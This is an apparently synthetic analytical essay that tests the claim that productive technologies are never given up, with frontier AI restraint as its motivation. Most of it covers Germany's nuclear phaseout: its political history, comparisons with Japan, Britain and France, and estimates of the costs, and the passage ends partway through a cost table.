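# Energy phaseouts and the claim that societies never give up productive technology

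## The claim and how to test it

A phaseout is a public decision to end the use of a working technology by a set date. Italy shut its four nuclear power plants by 1990, after a referendum, and Germany closed its last reactors in April 2023. Britain and other countries have phased out coal-fired power stations. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, governments worldwide ended the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

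Some writers on technology think a technology that offers large advantages will be developed and used whatever societies decide, so bans only delay it. We call this the inevitability claim. The idea is old, but it now matters for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of building more capable ones), because if it is true, there is little sense in trying to hold frontier AI back. Whether energy phaseouts are counterexamples, as they appear to be, depends on exactly what the claim asserts and on what the countries that adopted them really gave up.

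### The argument from Mechanize

The fullest recent statement of the claim is *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). The three have a stake in the answer, because they run Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate all work, and their essay closes with a recruitment notice. They compare humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor even if people put barriers in its way.

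Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on nearly the same telephone on the same day in 1876. If inventions arrive as soon as their prerequisites are in place, they argue, no particular inventor's choice matters much.

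The other part is convergence. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs had developed separately from Europe for more than 10,000 years, but they too had irrigated fields, gridded streets, currency, a tax bureaucracy and a standing army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a given problem often has only one efficient solution. They also cite octopuses and vertebrates, which independently evolved similar camera-like eyes.

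The Aztec example is weaker than it looks. Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, points out in his reply, *Technocalvinism*, that the Aztecs put wheels on children's toys but never built carts. He rejects the usual explanation, a lack of draught animals, because people can push handcarts. Evidence about invention also doesn't settle whether phaseouts can happen. The case of Hall and Héroult shows that aluminium smelting would have been invented without either man, but it doesn't show whether a country that has a technology will keep using it. Phaseouts come long after invention, and Germany closed its reactors even though its engineers still know how they work.

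The argument therefore depends on what Barnett and colleagues say about use, where they discuss nuclear power themselves. They accept that governments have held it back, but they think this was easy because substitutes "work about as well for nearly as cheap". A country without reactors can burn coal, oil or gas, or build hydroelectric dams. They think the true test is a technology with no substitute, and their example is nuclear weapons, which many countries built and kept despite international efforts against proliferation. They also cite three controls that failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored the printing press, but Protestantism still grew. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers carried the designs abroad. The United States treated strong encryption as a munition in the 1990s, but the policy collapsed within five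 years.

None of those three cases involved a society trying to give up a technology. Britain kept its machines and wanted to keep them from others, and the American government used encryption heavily. The cases are evidence that knowledge leaks across borders, which matters for any worldwide ban but has little bearing on whether a country can close its own plants.

Barnett and colleagues admit one apparent exception, human cloning. They discount it because cloning would take many decades, perhaps centuries, to give a country an edge, and only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. They end with a narrower claim than they began with, covering technologies with "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and they count AI among these.

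The broad claim is that societies never give up a productive technology, meaning one that gives its users a greater net benefit than the best alternative available at the time. A single clear case of a society phasing out such a technology would refute it. The narrow claim is that societies never give up technologies that have overwhelming advantages and no substitute. Phaseouts can count against this claim only to a degree, and they count more when the substitute was poorer and the country lost more.

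### Two collections of counterexamples

Two research projects have looked for technologies that people could have pursued profitably but did not. One is the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely course of AI. A case counts for this project if some actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held off because of downsides that would not directly affect that actor, such as ethical objections or risks to strangers. The project collects candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, chooses a promising one, and then records how much value the actor gave up and what caused the restraint.

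By late 2023, AI Impacts' case list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, held three finished studies, all by Jeffrey Heninger. One is on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the climate, which is listed as worth one to ten trillion dollars a year by mid-century. Another is on vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. The third, on nuclear power, is *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). It sorts countries into those that embraced nuclear power, like France, which gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors; those that run reactors but have made new ones prohibitively expensive, like the United States; those that chose to close theirs after the Fukushima accident of 2011, like Germany; and those that have done without for decades, like Italy. CFCs were on a longer list of plausible cases that AI Impacts had not yet investigated.

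Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, collected a broader set of cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022), published on Verfassungsblog, a forum for legal scholars. Maas defines restraint as a decision to hold off indefinitely on developing a technology, or at least on deploying it, but also counts long delays and projects that governments dropped halfway. The examples include the Tokugawa shoguns' 250-year ban on firearms, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a ten-gigaton bomb that Edward Teller planned but nobody built. In comments on the forum LessWrong, Maas put the longlist at about 160 candidates, many of which still needed much more analysis, and described sorting them by whether an actor held back alone, by agreement with others, or under outside pressure. Maas also grades each case on how strong the restraint was and how well it transfers to advanced AI, and describes the grades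 as subjective.

Maas's list also includes nuclear weapons, which Barnett and colleagues treat as the true test. States undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. This counts against the idea that nobody forgoes a decisive weapon, but it does not refute it. Several of the states that stopped had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, which is a partial substitute, and the states with the largest arsenals kept them.

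The most common complaint about both collections is that many of the technologies in them were uneconomical. Maas wrote that electric cars lost the American market of the early 1900s because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, found this deeply implausible because batteries could not match petrol until recently, and their energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. Another reader answered that the two explanations are hard to separate, because electric cars' short range and lack of a hand crank made them seem feminine. That may be right, but engineering would then still explain much of why electric cars lost.

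Maas concedes that governments dropped some of the technologies because they were unviable, too costly or redundant, but argues that the opposite mistake is common too. Historians remember the weapons that states built, and when a state turns one down out of caution, people later assume that it would never have worked. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that favours building the means to halt AI, also concedes that past cases often involve technology with "modest short-term benefits".

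Katja Grace of AI Impacts tried to answer this point in advance. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) excludes machines that nobody builds because they are worthless, and lists only valuable technologies that people slowed because of safety or ethical concerns. One example is the US ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. Grace is unsure about some entries, though, and notes that chemical weapons may simply not be useful.

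A further difficulty is that a technology worth a trillion dollars to humanity may be worth only ten billion to anyone in a position to pursue it. In *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, a summary of Heninger's three studies that AI Impacts also published as *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Korzekwa (2023) names this as the biggest reason for doubt. A faster vaccine saves many lives, but the company that makes it may earn no more for being early. Nuclear power spares people the smoke from coal, but utilities can't charge them for the cleaner air.

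Finally, both projects collect cases of restraint, so they can show that restraint is possible but not how often it fails. A commenter on Heninger's essay *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, which relies on the same cases, objected that it leaves out bans that did not work, and suggested that those mostly concern things people can make cheaply and in secret.

### Four ways of not using a technology

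Much of the quarrel over these lists comes from putting different events under one heading.

Some countries never adopt a technology, as with Denmark and Ireland, which have made nuclear power illegal without ever having had a commercial reactor. Such a country has no plants to write off and no workforce to pay, and we can only guess at the benefits it forgoes.

People may also lose interest in a technology. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build thinking machines and moved the money to more applied computing. Maas counts this as an abandoned technology. AI Impacts classes the "AI winters", periods when AI funding dried up, separately as missed opportunities. That seems the better choice, because funders had stopped expecting results and the money returned when results came. If anything, this history supports the inevitability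 claim.

A technology can also be priced out. American utilities that began building reactors in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build them, and paid nine times as much, as those that had begun in the 1960s. Heninger blames safety rules that grew stricter during construction, and is unsure whether opponents of nuclear power intended the result. No American law required the utilities to stop. Cheap gas can undercut a coal plant without a regulator being involved at all.

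The last possibility is a phaseout, in which a public authority sets a date for closing something that works. Phaseouts are especially useful for testing the inevitability claim because the plants or factories already exist, and their output and running costs are known. An estimate of what the country gave up therefore does not depend on a forecast of how the technology might have turned out.

### Four questions for every case

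Even a deliberate ending may prove less than it seems to. These are the questions to put to each one.

1. *Was the technology productive?* The answer can differ between building and running. Heninger cites estimates by the investment bank Lazard that electricity from a new American reactor costs $129 to $198 per megawatt-hour, against $44 to $73 from a new gas plant, while keeping an existing reactor going costs about $29. A government that forbids new reactors may be forbidding something that nobody wanted to build. Closing a sound one is another matter.
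2. *Did giving it up cost the country something?* This needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the phaseout. It is a separate question from productivity because the owner's accounts leave out smoke, carbon emissions and the risk of accidents. A coal plant can earn money for its owner and still do the country more harm than good, in which case closing it is a gain. The cost also includes any competitive penalty, meaning what a country loses to rivals that keep using the technology.
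3. *Was the choice political rather than commercial?* The check is whether the owners would have closed at about the same date anyway. A law that sets 2030 as the end for plants due to go bankrupt in 2028 has ended nothing.
4. *Did it last?* Governments can repeal a phaseout, postpone it or let owners build again. The inevitability claim allows for delay, so a ban that lasts five years fits it comfortably.

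The criteria for testing the claim should be fixed before looking at the cases. Drago complains that the Mechanize position is unfalsifiable, because its defenders can declare any technology that people leave unused to have been unimportant all along. The complaint is fair, but it also applies to the other side, since anyone who wants a precedent can call every cancelled project an act of restraint. The easiest criterion to bend is how long a phaseout must last. No national vote against nuclear power is yet fifty years old, so there is no evidence of permanence, and Barnett and colleagues regard a single generation as too short to tell in the case of cloning. A workable standard is whether a phaseout has survived a change of government and at least one shock that made going back attractive, such as a jump in the price of gas.

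### Power plants and CFCs

The question about cost is hard to answer for a power plant without knowing how the electricity system makes up for its closure. Capacity is the most power a plant can deliver at any moment, in megawatts, and generation is the energy it delivers over time, in megawatt-hours. The capacity factor is a plant's generation as a share of what it would generate if it always ran at full capacity. It is about 90 percent for American reactors, which run almost continuously, and about 70 percent for French ones, which operators turn up and down to follow demand. A 1,000-megawatt reactor at 90 percent generates 7.9 million megawatt-hours a year (1,000 megawatts × 8,760 hours × 0.9). Wind turbines with a capacity factor of 30 percent would need 3,000 megawatts of capacity to match that, and would still deliver little on a calm evening, when the grid needs plants that operators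 can switch on at will. Because supply has to equal demand at every moment, existing coal and gas plants immediately run for more hours, and neighbouring countries send more power or receive less. Over some years, investors build new plants. Operators generally use the plants that are cheapest to run first, and in most wholesale markets the most expensive one in use sets the price for all, so losing a reactor can raise the price of every megawatt-hour sold. The size of the increase depends on fuel prices, so the same closure can be cheap one year and expensive the next. Uranium is a small part of a reactor's cost, but a gas plant turns only roughly half the energy in its fuel into electricity, so each extra €10 per megawatt-hour of gas adds about €20 to the cost of a megawatt-hour of its power.

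CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists working for General Motors developed them as refrigerants around 1930 to replace gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household if the refrigerator leaked. CFCs do not burn, are barely toxic and were cheap to make, and manufacturers soon also used them in air conditioners and spray cans, to make the bubbles in insulating foam, and to clean circuit boards. Because CFCs are chemically stable, they drift intact into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine that destroys ozone. Some users could replace them much more easily than others. Deodorant makers could switch to butane or a pump, but refrigerator makers needed a new fluid and often a redesigned compressor.

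### One country or all of them

Countries mostly run their own electricity systems but share the ozone layer, so they have tended to phase out power sources individually and ozone-depleting chemicals jointly. The two kinds of phaseout therefore test different versions of the inevitability claim.

The national version of the claim is that no country will give up a productive technology, because rivals that keep it will get ahead. One costly, lasting and politically chosen phaseout is enough to refute this. The worldwide version is that humanity as a whole will go on using the technology, and national phaseouts can't refute this while anyone still uses it. Germany, for example, closed its reactors while neighboring France kept its own. A country in Germany's position can even import nuclear electricity after closing its own plants.

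A worldwide ban differs from a national phaseout in kind as well as difficulty. A country that acts alone bears the whole competitive penalty but doesn't need other governments to agree. Under a worldwide ban that holds, there are no rivals to fall behind, but every government has to join, and each has a reason to cheat or to stay out and sell to the rest. Success at either is weak evidence about the other, because a national phaseout tests a country's willingness to accept economic losses, while a treaty depends much more on rules and monitoring.

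Korzekwa notes that technologies usually get cheaper by about the same percentage each time total production doubles, and that reactors followed this pattern until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition slowed construction and the learning that came from it. If that is right, a few large countries that turn away from a technology can leave it more expensive and less developed for everyone else.

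## How Germany decided to close its nuclear plants

The German parliament voted to end nuclear power in 2002, put off the end in 2010 and brought it forward again in 2011. The last three reactors closed on 15 April 2023. In the 1950s, every large party had wanted the technology. The Social Democrats (SPD), the main party of the left, wrote in their programme at the time that atomic energy could "create prosperity for all", and the Nuclear Energy Act of 1959 made promoting it an official aim. Companies built 32 commercial reactors between 1962 and 1989, and the nuclear share of German electricity peaked at 30.7 percent in 1999, as Winter recounts in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* (2013). Winter is a law professor in Bremen who has also acted as counsel in nuclear lawsuits.

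### From a building site to a party

Opposition began with disputes over particular plants. In 1975 protesters occupied the building site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, a small town on the upper Rhine, for nine months. Winter attributes much of the movement's success to an unusual alliance between conservative farmers and left-wing academics, which gave it access to more than one political camp. Sympathetic scientists and lawyers wrote counter-reports, founded research institutes such as the Öko-Institut in Freiburg, and spoke at licensing hearings. They argued that nobody could rule out a large accident, that routine emissions harmed people's health, and that there was no safe place for the waste.

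These arguments mostly failed in court. A Freiburg court ruled that the Wyhl reactor needed an extra concrete shell around its pressure vessel, but higher courts overturned the ruling as excessive. The state government of Baden-Württemberg nevertheless gave in to the protesters and refused the remaining licences. In 1979 the premier of Lower Saxony withdrew support for a nuclear complex at Gorleben. North Rhine-Westphalia later refused an operating licence for a finished fast-breeder reactor at Kalkar, whose building permits had survived every lawsuit. German states issue the licences for nuclear plants, so opponents could stop a project by winning over a single state government.

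The movement also produced a party, the Greens. They were a newly formed group when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, and the accident helped them win 3.2 percent of the West German vote in the European election that June. According to the Australian magazine Inside Story, the result brought them enough public money to set up a national organisation. Later that year they won their first seats in a state parliament with 5.1 percent of the vote, and in 1983 they entered the Bundestag, the federal parliament. Germany gives seats in proportion to votes to any party with at least 5 percent, so a party with one strong cause and modest support could get in and stay in. In 1984 the Greens proposed a bill to close every nuclear installation immediately, and the other parties voted it down.

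The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 turned the much larger SPD against nuclear power. The party adopted a nuclear exit at its 1987 conference and introduced its own bill, which also failed. The governing Christian Democrats (CDU) and Free Democrats (FDP) still supported nuclear power and blamed the accident on unsafe Soviet reactor design. SPD-led states then tried to slow the plants down by demanding extensive paperwork for each licence or alteration. Federal ministers ordered them to speed up, and the Constitutional Court sided with the ministers in 1990.

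When parliament banned new reactors in 2002, nobody had started building one in Germany for two decades. AI Impacts dates the last construction start to 1982 and blames rising regulatory costs. Electricity demand also stagnated in the 1990s and prices were low, so utilities had little reason to order more reactors. Siemens, which had helped build every German reactor, looked for business abroad and in wind turbines, and sold its reactor division to the French company Framatome in 2001. The ban is therefore poor evidence against the claim that societies never give up productive technology, and the decision to close reactors that were running well is much better evidence.

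### An allowance for every reactor

In 1998 the SPD and the Greens formed a federal government and promised an exit from nuclear power that would be "comprehensive and irreversible". They negotiated with the four large utilities that owned the plants, reached an agreement in 2000, signed it in 2001 and turned it into law in 2002. The law prohibited new reactors and limited how much more electricity each existing one could generate. A reactor had to close once it had used up its allowance, which corresponded to a working life of about 32 years.

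A 1,300-megawatt reactor that started up in 1985 and ran at a capacity factor of 90 percent would generate about 10.2 million megawatt-hours a year. At the start of 2000 it would have had 17 of its 32 allotted years left, and so a remaining allowance of about 174 million megawatt-hours, enough to last until 2017. If it stood idle for two years of repairs, it could run until 2019, because the law limited the electricity a reactor could generate rather than its years of operation. The owner could also transfer allowances from an old plant to a newer one, which the government permitted to encourage companies to shut the oldest plants early.

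Federal judges struck down several licences for the reactor at Mülheim-Kärlich, on the Rhine near Koblenz, because the authorities had made procedural errors and neglected the risk of earthquakes. The plant had already been running, and its owner threatened to sue the state for issuing unlawful licences. In a settlement, the owner dropped the claim and stopped applying for new licences, and in return it could use Mülheim-Kärlich's generating allowance at its other plants. Winter calls the court case a Pyrrhic victory for the plant's opponents, since closing one reactor lengthened the lives of others.

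The scheme won the utilities' consent by leaving the closing dates open. An idle reactor kept its allowance, so a company that expected a friendlier government had a reason to run its older plants sparingly and wait. The promise that the exit would be irreversible had no legal force, because any later parliamentary majority could amend the law.

### Extension, accident and exit

Angela Merkel of the CDU became chancellor in 2005 in a coalition with the SPD, and the 2002 phaseout law stayed in place. In 2006 she called it "absurd to shut down technologically safe nuclear power plants that don't emit CO2", according to DW's *Fukushima triggered Germany's nuclear phaseout*. After the 2009 election she was able to govern with the pro-nuclear FDP instead, and in September 2010 the new coalition made its own deal with the four utilities. The deal let the seven reactors built before 1980 run for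 eight more years on average, and the ten newer ones for fourteen. In return, the companies had to pay a tax on nuclear fuel that would help fund renewable energy. Parliament passed the package in late October, and it became law in December.

The extension gave seven reactors 8 more years each and ten reactors 14 more, a total of 196 years of reactor operation, but it kept the ban on new reactors. Merkel's government described nuclear power as a "bridge technology" that would serve until renewables could take over. Under the extension, a reactor that opened in 1989 would have closed in about 2035, after 46 years. By 2010 the main parties had come to agree that nuclear power should end, though they still disagreed about when.

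On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami struck Japan and caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. Three days later Merkel suspended the extension. Her government announced a three-month safety review and ordered the seven oldest reactors to stop during the review. It also kept shut an eighth, Krümmel, which had been out of service since 2009 because of safety problems. Merkel appointed an Ethics Commission, which concluded that Germany could replace its reactors at an affordable cost and still meet its climate targets. Winter calls this a bold conclusion to endorse, given how uncertain such forecasts are.

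On 30 June 2011 the Bundestag passed the new law by 513 votes to 79. Most of the votes against came from the Left party, which wanted a faster exit, so hardly anyone in parliament was defending nuclear power. The law withdrew the extra generating allowances granted in 2010, permanently closed the eight idle reactors and set a closing date for each of the other nine, the last at the end of 2022. Fixed dates removed the operators' incentive to run a plant slowly and wait for the next election.

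The law was still in force when Merkel left office in December 2021 and the SPD formed a government with the Greens and the FDP. Three of the last six reactors closed that New Year's Eve. Two months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the gas Germany had counted on to ease its transition became scarce and very expensive. Most Germans now wanted to keep the reactors at least until the crisis was over, according to OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, and Bavaria's conservative premier, Markus Söder, campaigned on the issue. The SPD and the Greens refused to go beyond a short delay because opponents of nuclear power dominated their electorates. In October 2022 Chancellor Olaf Scholz ended a coalition dispute by ordering that the last three plants run no later than 15 April 2023, three and a half months past their legal closing date.

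The 2011 law survived both a change of government and a jump in the price of gas, so it lasted by the standard set out earlier, although Germans have since argued about restarting reactors. The 2002 law did not last, because it survived one change of government but fell after the next.

### What changed between October and March

Merkel's government gave up its extension of reactor lifetimes less than five months after parliament had passed it. Nothing had happened to any German reactor in the meantime. Earthquakes and tsunamis are a much smaller danger in Germany than in Japan, and *Germany's Energy and Climate Policy as an Ecology of Games* (Schneider 2025) cites a comparison by Rinscheid and colleagues in which Germany scored low on both technical and natural risk but reacted more strongly than any other country. Schneider's review of the research lists more than a dozen explanations for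 the reversal. Those that rely only on conditions already present in October 2010, when parliament passed the extension, cannot explain why the government dropped it the following March.

General dislike of nuclear power does not by itself explain the decision, because it was already widespread before the Fukushima accident. According to a summary from the University of Texas at Austin (2014), only 17 percent of respondents in one poll wanted to cancel the phaseout altogether. Even among supporters of the FDP, the most pro-nuclear party, 47 percent favoured a long-term phaseout and 25 percent a quick one. A separate poll in February 2011, a month before the accident, had similar results. Merkel's coalition had extended the reactors' lives against the wishes of most voters, including many of its own, and had judged the political risk acceptable. After the accident, support for a phaseout rose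 to about nine in ten. More importantly, people who had mildly disliked nuclear power began to care enough to change their vote.

Baden-Württemberg, which the CDU had governed for almost six decades, held its state election on 27 March, sixteen days after the earthquake in Japan. Its premier, Stefan Mappus, was an ally of Merkel and a prominent supporter of nuclear power. The Greens doubled their share of the vote and took the premiership, the first they had won in any state. The approaching vote explains much of why Merkel acted within three days of the earthquake, and Winter says that the governing parties feared drastic losses. It explains less well why the government did not quietly end its safety review in the following months and let the old reactors restart.

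Several scholars think that Merkel wanted to get the nuclear issue out of politics permanently. Schneider is convinced by a detailed study by Tratzmiller (2018), which concludes that this was an important aim. A 2011 commentary on the environmental website Dialogue Earth similarly argued that an all-party consensus would leave the opposition nothing to campaign on in the 2013 federal election. Jahn and Korolczuk (2012), whose work Schneider also reviews, compared Germany with other industrialised countries and found that no other major economy had changed course so sharply. They interpreted the decision as part of a realignment of German voters. On this view, the government was responding to a lasting shift in party competition that mainly benefited the Greens, as well as to short-term pressure.

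The 2002 law made such a quick retreat possible. Merkel's coalition could return to a schedule that the utilities had once signed and that her own government had administered from 2005 to 2009, rather than design and defend an untested one. *Comparing electricity transitions*, by Cherp, Vinichenko and colleagues, calculates that the reactors closed in 2011 were between 31 and 36 years old, and that the remaining ones would be in the same range on their planned closing dates, very close to the 32 years of the Red-Green plan. Schneider describes 2011 as a more radical break than the original decision. That is true of the fixed dates and the immediate closures, but much less true of the amount of electricity production lost.

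The 2011 decision also built on years of policy in favour of renewable energy, the political scientist Miranda Schreurs argues in *The politics of phase-out*. She reports that renewables supplied about a quarter of German electricity by 2012, up from about 3 percent in 1990. The policy had backing from across the political spectrum, including from small and medium-sized companies that earned money from the new industry. The growth of renewables made an early exit look affordable but did not force the decision, since they had been growing just as fast in 2010, when the government used them as an argument for keeping nuclear plants running longer.

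The poor outlook for new reactors had a similar effect. With no new plants on order, few companies had a future in the industry to defend, and Uekoetter (2012), in *Fukushima and the Lessons of History*, calls the accident the nail in the coffin of the German industry. The operators of existing plants, however, had a great deal to lose. They had just accepted a new tax in exchange for longer running times. They probably wouldn't have done so if the plants were about to close for commercial reasons, so the closures of 2011 were a political choice.

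### Germany beside Japan and Britain

The studies that compare countries deal less with the spring of 2011 than with the conditions that made an exit possible at all.

Cherp and colleagues compared Germany with Japan from 1970 onwards because the two countries are alike in many ways that might matter. Both are rich, rebuilt themselves after the war, have little oil or gas, and expanded nuclear power quickly in the 1970s and 1980s. In the 1990s, however, Japan built fifteen more reactors and Germany built none. They attribute this partly to need. The two countries used about the same amount of electricity in 1970, but by 2010 Japan used almost 80 percent more. Germany also generated 75 to 90 percent of its electricity from domestic sources, mostly coal, while Japan generated only 20 to 45 percent, even with uranium counted as domestic. Without reactors, Japan would have depended heavily on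 imported fuel.

The balance of interests was the other part of the explanation. In Japan, the nuclear industry included about 10,000 companies and 80,000 jobs in 2010, and manufacturers and utilities lobbied together. In Germany, the manufacturers had moved away from nuclear power, so the utilities lobbied alone. They faced a young wind industry, which by the early 2000s had at least as many workers as the nuclear industry, and an old coal industry with strong ties to the SPD. When demand is flat, coal and nuclear plants compete for the same sales. Cherp and colleagues conclude that a coalition of Greens who wanted renewables and Social Democrats who wanted coal defeated a weakened nuclear industry. Coal received about €35 billion in subsidies between 1997 and 2003 and an exemption from a new energy tax. Jewell (2017), a co-author, counts this among the "dubious political compromises" that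 can lie behind a victory for renewables.

This argument is persuasive about 2002 but much less so about 2011, when neither the Greens nor the SPD was in government. The study deliberately left out public opinion and social movements, on the grounds that anti-nuclear feeling was also strong in Japan and that its effects are hard to isolate. It can therefore show that the interests mattered without ruling out that the movement did too. The same accident also changed policy in Japan, where the government gave up its plan to get 53 percent of electricity from reactors by 2030 and later settled on a target of 20 to 22 percent.

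*Comparing Nuclear Power Trajectories in Germany And the UK* (Johnstone and Stirling, 2015) uses nine criteria from the research literature to assess which country was likelier to abandon nuclear power. Four criteria about the energy business pointed clearly to Britain, and a fifth, the strength of the renewables industry, gave a mixed result. Nuclear power supplied about 19 percent of electricity in Britain and 25 percent in Germany. Between 1974 and 2008, German applicants filed about 1,050 patents on civilian nuclear technology, and British applicants about 250. Britain also had 40 percent of Europe's economically usable wind, which gave it a better substitute for nuclear power. Yet Britain was planning the largest programme of new reactors in western Europe.

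The criteria that matched events were political. Germany has a Green party with real power, a federal system and a larger protest movement than Britain's, and it has no nuclear weapons or nuclear submarines. Britain has both, and Rolls-Royce builds the submarines' reactors. Johnstone and Stirling suspect that the military programme has helped to sustain civilian nuclear power in Britain. They also found that Germany ranked higher than Britain in three international indices of democracy, and suggest that the quality of a democracy affects its ability to give up an established technology.

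Their study covers only two countries and nine criteria, so several explanations fit equally well, and they describe their findings as correlation. Their point about democracy is the weakest, because Finland ranks second of thirty on one of the indices, far above Germany, and was building new reactors.

The two studies seem to contradict each other about whether the German nuclear industry was strong, largely because they measured different things. One used patents since 1974, which show that German engineers had learned a lot. Cherp and colleagues looked at who still expected to sell reactors, and by 2001 almost nobody did. Expected sales are probably the better guide to lobbying, since a company has little reason to lobby for a business it has sold.

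### What Fukushima did that protest had not

Hockenos (2011), in *Germany's nuclear endgame*, credits the decision to the persistence of the anti-nuclear movement. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Understanding the German Nuclear Exit* presents it as the result of fifty years of democratic debate rather than a panicked reaction. The foundation is affiliated with the Greens and has an interest in that reading, but the history supports much of it. By 2010 protest had stopped individual projects, created a party, won over the SPD and produced a law. The movement's age also helps explain why Germany gave up nuclear power before coal. Germans were campaigning against reactors well before they had a public debate about the climate, as The Conversation's *Why Germany ditched nuclear before coal and why it won't go back* points out.

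Still, the movement was losing in 2010. It had no influence over the CDU and the FDP, whose leaders could say after Chernobyl that such accidents happened to badly designed Soviet reactors. According to Winter, Merkel reasoned in March 2011 that if a country as technically advanced as Japan could not prevent an accident like Fukushima, the use of nuclear power was fundamentally in question. Winter gives the movement great weight but doubts that Germany would have decided on an exit without Chernobyl and Fukushima. German media covered Fukushima far more heavily than media elsewhere, which kept the argument in front of voters until the state election and beyond.

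Without the accident, the extension would probably have lasted at least until 2013, when the CDU next needed the SPD as a coalition partner. What would have followed is uncertain, but the ban on new reactors would have remained, so the most likely alternative to the 2023 exit is a slower one in the 2030s.

France had no comparable way to turn the shock into law. Its government had launched a huge nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate, and decisions about it remained in Paris, so protesters had no regional government to win over. French opponents had also held protests of hundreds of thousands of people, as had Spanish opponents in 1977, and Johnstone and Stirling use both cases to show that large protests alone change little. German reactors supplied 22 percent of the country's electricity in 2010, and French reactors roughly 70 to 75 percent,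 so a French government that copied Merkel's order would have had to replace most of the country's power supply.

Britain is harder to explain, because its public was not much fonder of nuclear power than Germany's. In 1982 polls, 52 percent of Germans but only 34 percent of the British supported new reactors. A few months after Chernobyl, 70 percent of Germans and 75 percent of the British were opposed. By 2005 the British were a little more favourable, when 33 percent thought reactors were safe enough to build more, against 22 percent in Germany. These differences in opinion are small compared with the difference in policy. But Britain elects its members of parliament by simple majority in each constituency, and the Greens won their first seat only in 2010. The largest parties in England all supported new reactors. Campaign groups had walked out of official consultations that they considered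 a sham, and Britain had no earlier exit law to revive.

Having an anti-nuclear party in government is not enough by itself to end nuclear power. The Finnish Greens entered government in 1995, before the German Greens, and could not stop their country from building more reactors. The German Greens had a large coalition partner that had already turned against nuclear power, and in 2011 an election took place sixteen days after the Fukushima accident. British voters who turned against nuclear power that March had no large anti-nuclear party to switch to, and the next general election was four years away.

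## What Germany gave up

The reactors that parliament voted to close in 2011 were among the cheapest power plants in Germany to run. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) assumes that each extra megawatt-hour from a reactor cost about $10 to produce, less than from any coal or gas plant. The average wholesale price was $70.70 per megawatt-hour in 2010. In 2017, when coal was cheaper and wind and solar power had spread, it was still $41.80.

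The $10 figure leaves out most of the cost of wages, maintenance and refurbishment. *What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?* (Emblemsvåg, 2024) puts the full cost of keeping Germany's 2002 fleet running at about $5.5 billion a year, or $30 per megawatt-hour, close to Lazard's figure for existing American reactors. The ageing plants would have needed new equipment to run much longer, which a 2012 estimate put at €500 million per reactor. Spread over the extra years that Merkel's government had granted in 2010, that adds about €5 per megawatt-hour, which the market price would easily have covered.

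Two of the eight reactors closed in 2011 are doubtful examples of giving up productive technology. Brunsbüttel had been idle since 2007 and Krümmel since 2009, according to *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (Núñez-Mujica, Pineda and colleagues, 2026), a report for the pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet. Together they had a quarter of the capacity that closed that year. The other six were running profitably.

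### A Germany that kept its reactors

The cost of closing ten reactors is hard to see by comparing Germany in 2010 with Germany in 2017, because so much else changed. Over those years renewable capacity more than doubled, coal plants generated about as much as before, the wholesale electricity price fell by 41 percent, and net electricity exports rose from 3.5 to 33.5 million megawatt-hours. To measure the cost, economists have to estimate a counterfactual Germany in 2017, with the same wind farms, weather and fuel prices but ten more reactors, and compare it with the real one.

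Jarvis and colleagues used a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how much electricity each coal, gas or oil plant would generate in a given hour. They based the predictions on the weather, fuel and carbon prices, the plants available, and the demand left over after wind and solar. They trained the model on about 4.5 million hourly records of individual power plants from 2015 to 2017, and treated each border crossing as one more plant, with negative output whenever Germany was exporting. On records not used in training, the model explained 61 percent of the variation in hourly output and 93 percent in annual output.

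They then ran the model twice for every hour from 2010 to 2017. The first run used the demand that the plants actually had to meet. The second subtracted what the closed reactors would have generated at 80 percent of capacity. Suppose that in one hour the other plants had to supply 40,000 megawatts, and the closed reactors would have supplied 7,000. The second run shows which plants would have supplied the remaining 33,000. Any plant that generates more in the first run than in the second was replacing output from the closed reactors.

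The closures removed an average of 53.2 million megawatt-hours of nuclear output a year. Hard coal replaced 28.5 million of these, net imports 10.2 million and gas 8.3 million, and most of the rest came from lignite, a soft and especially dirty coal. Germany was still a net exporter of electricity, but its net exports were smaller than they would have been with the reactors. The 80 percent assumption is high for Brunsbüttel and Krümmel. If neither had restarted, the lost output would be about a quarter smaller.

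The last step was to put a price on each consequence:

| Yearly effect of the closures | Amount | Price | Cost in billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dearer fuel and imports | – | – | 1.6 |
| Extra carbon dioxide | 36.3 million tonnes | $50 a tonne | 1.8 |
| Extra deaths from air pollution | 1,100 | $7.9 million each | 8.7 |
| Extra illness from air pollution | – | – | 0.2 |
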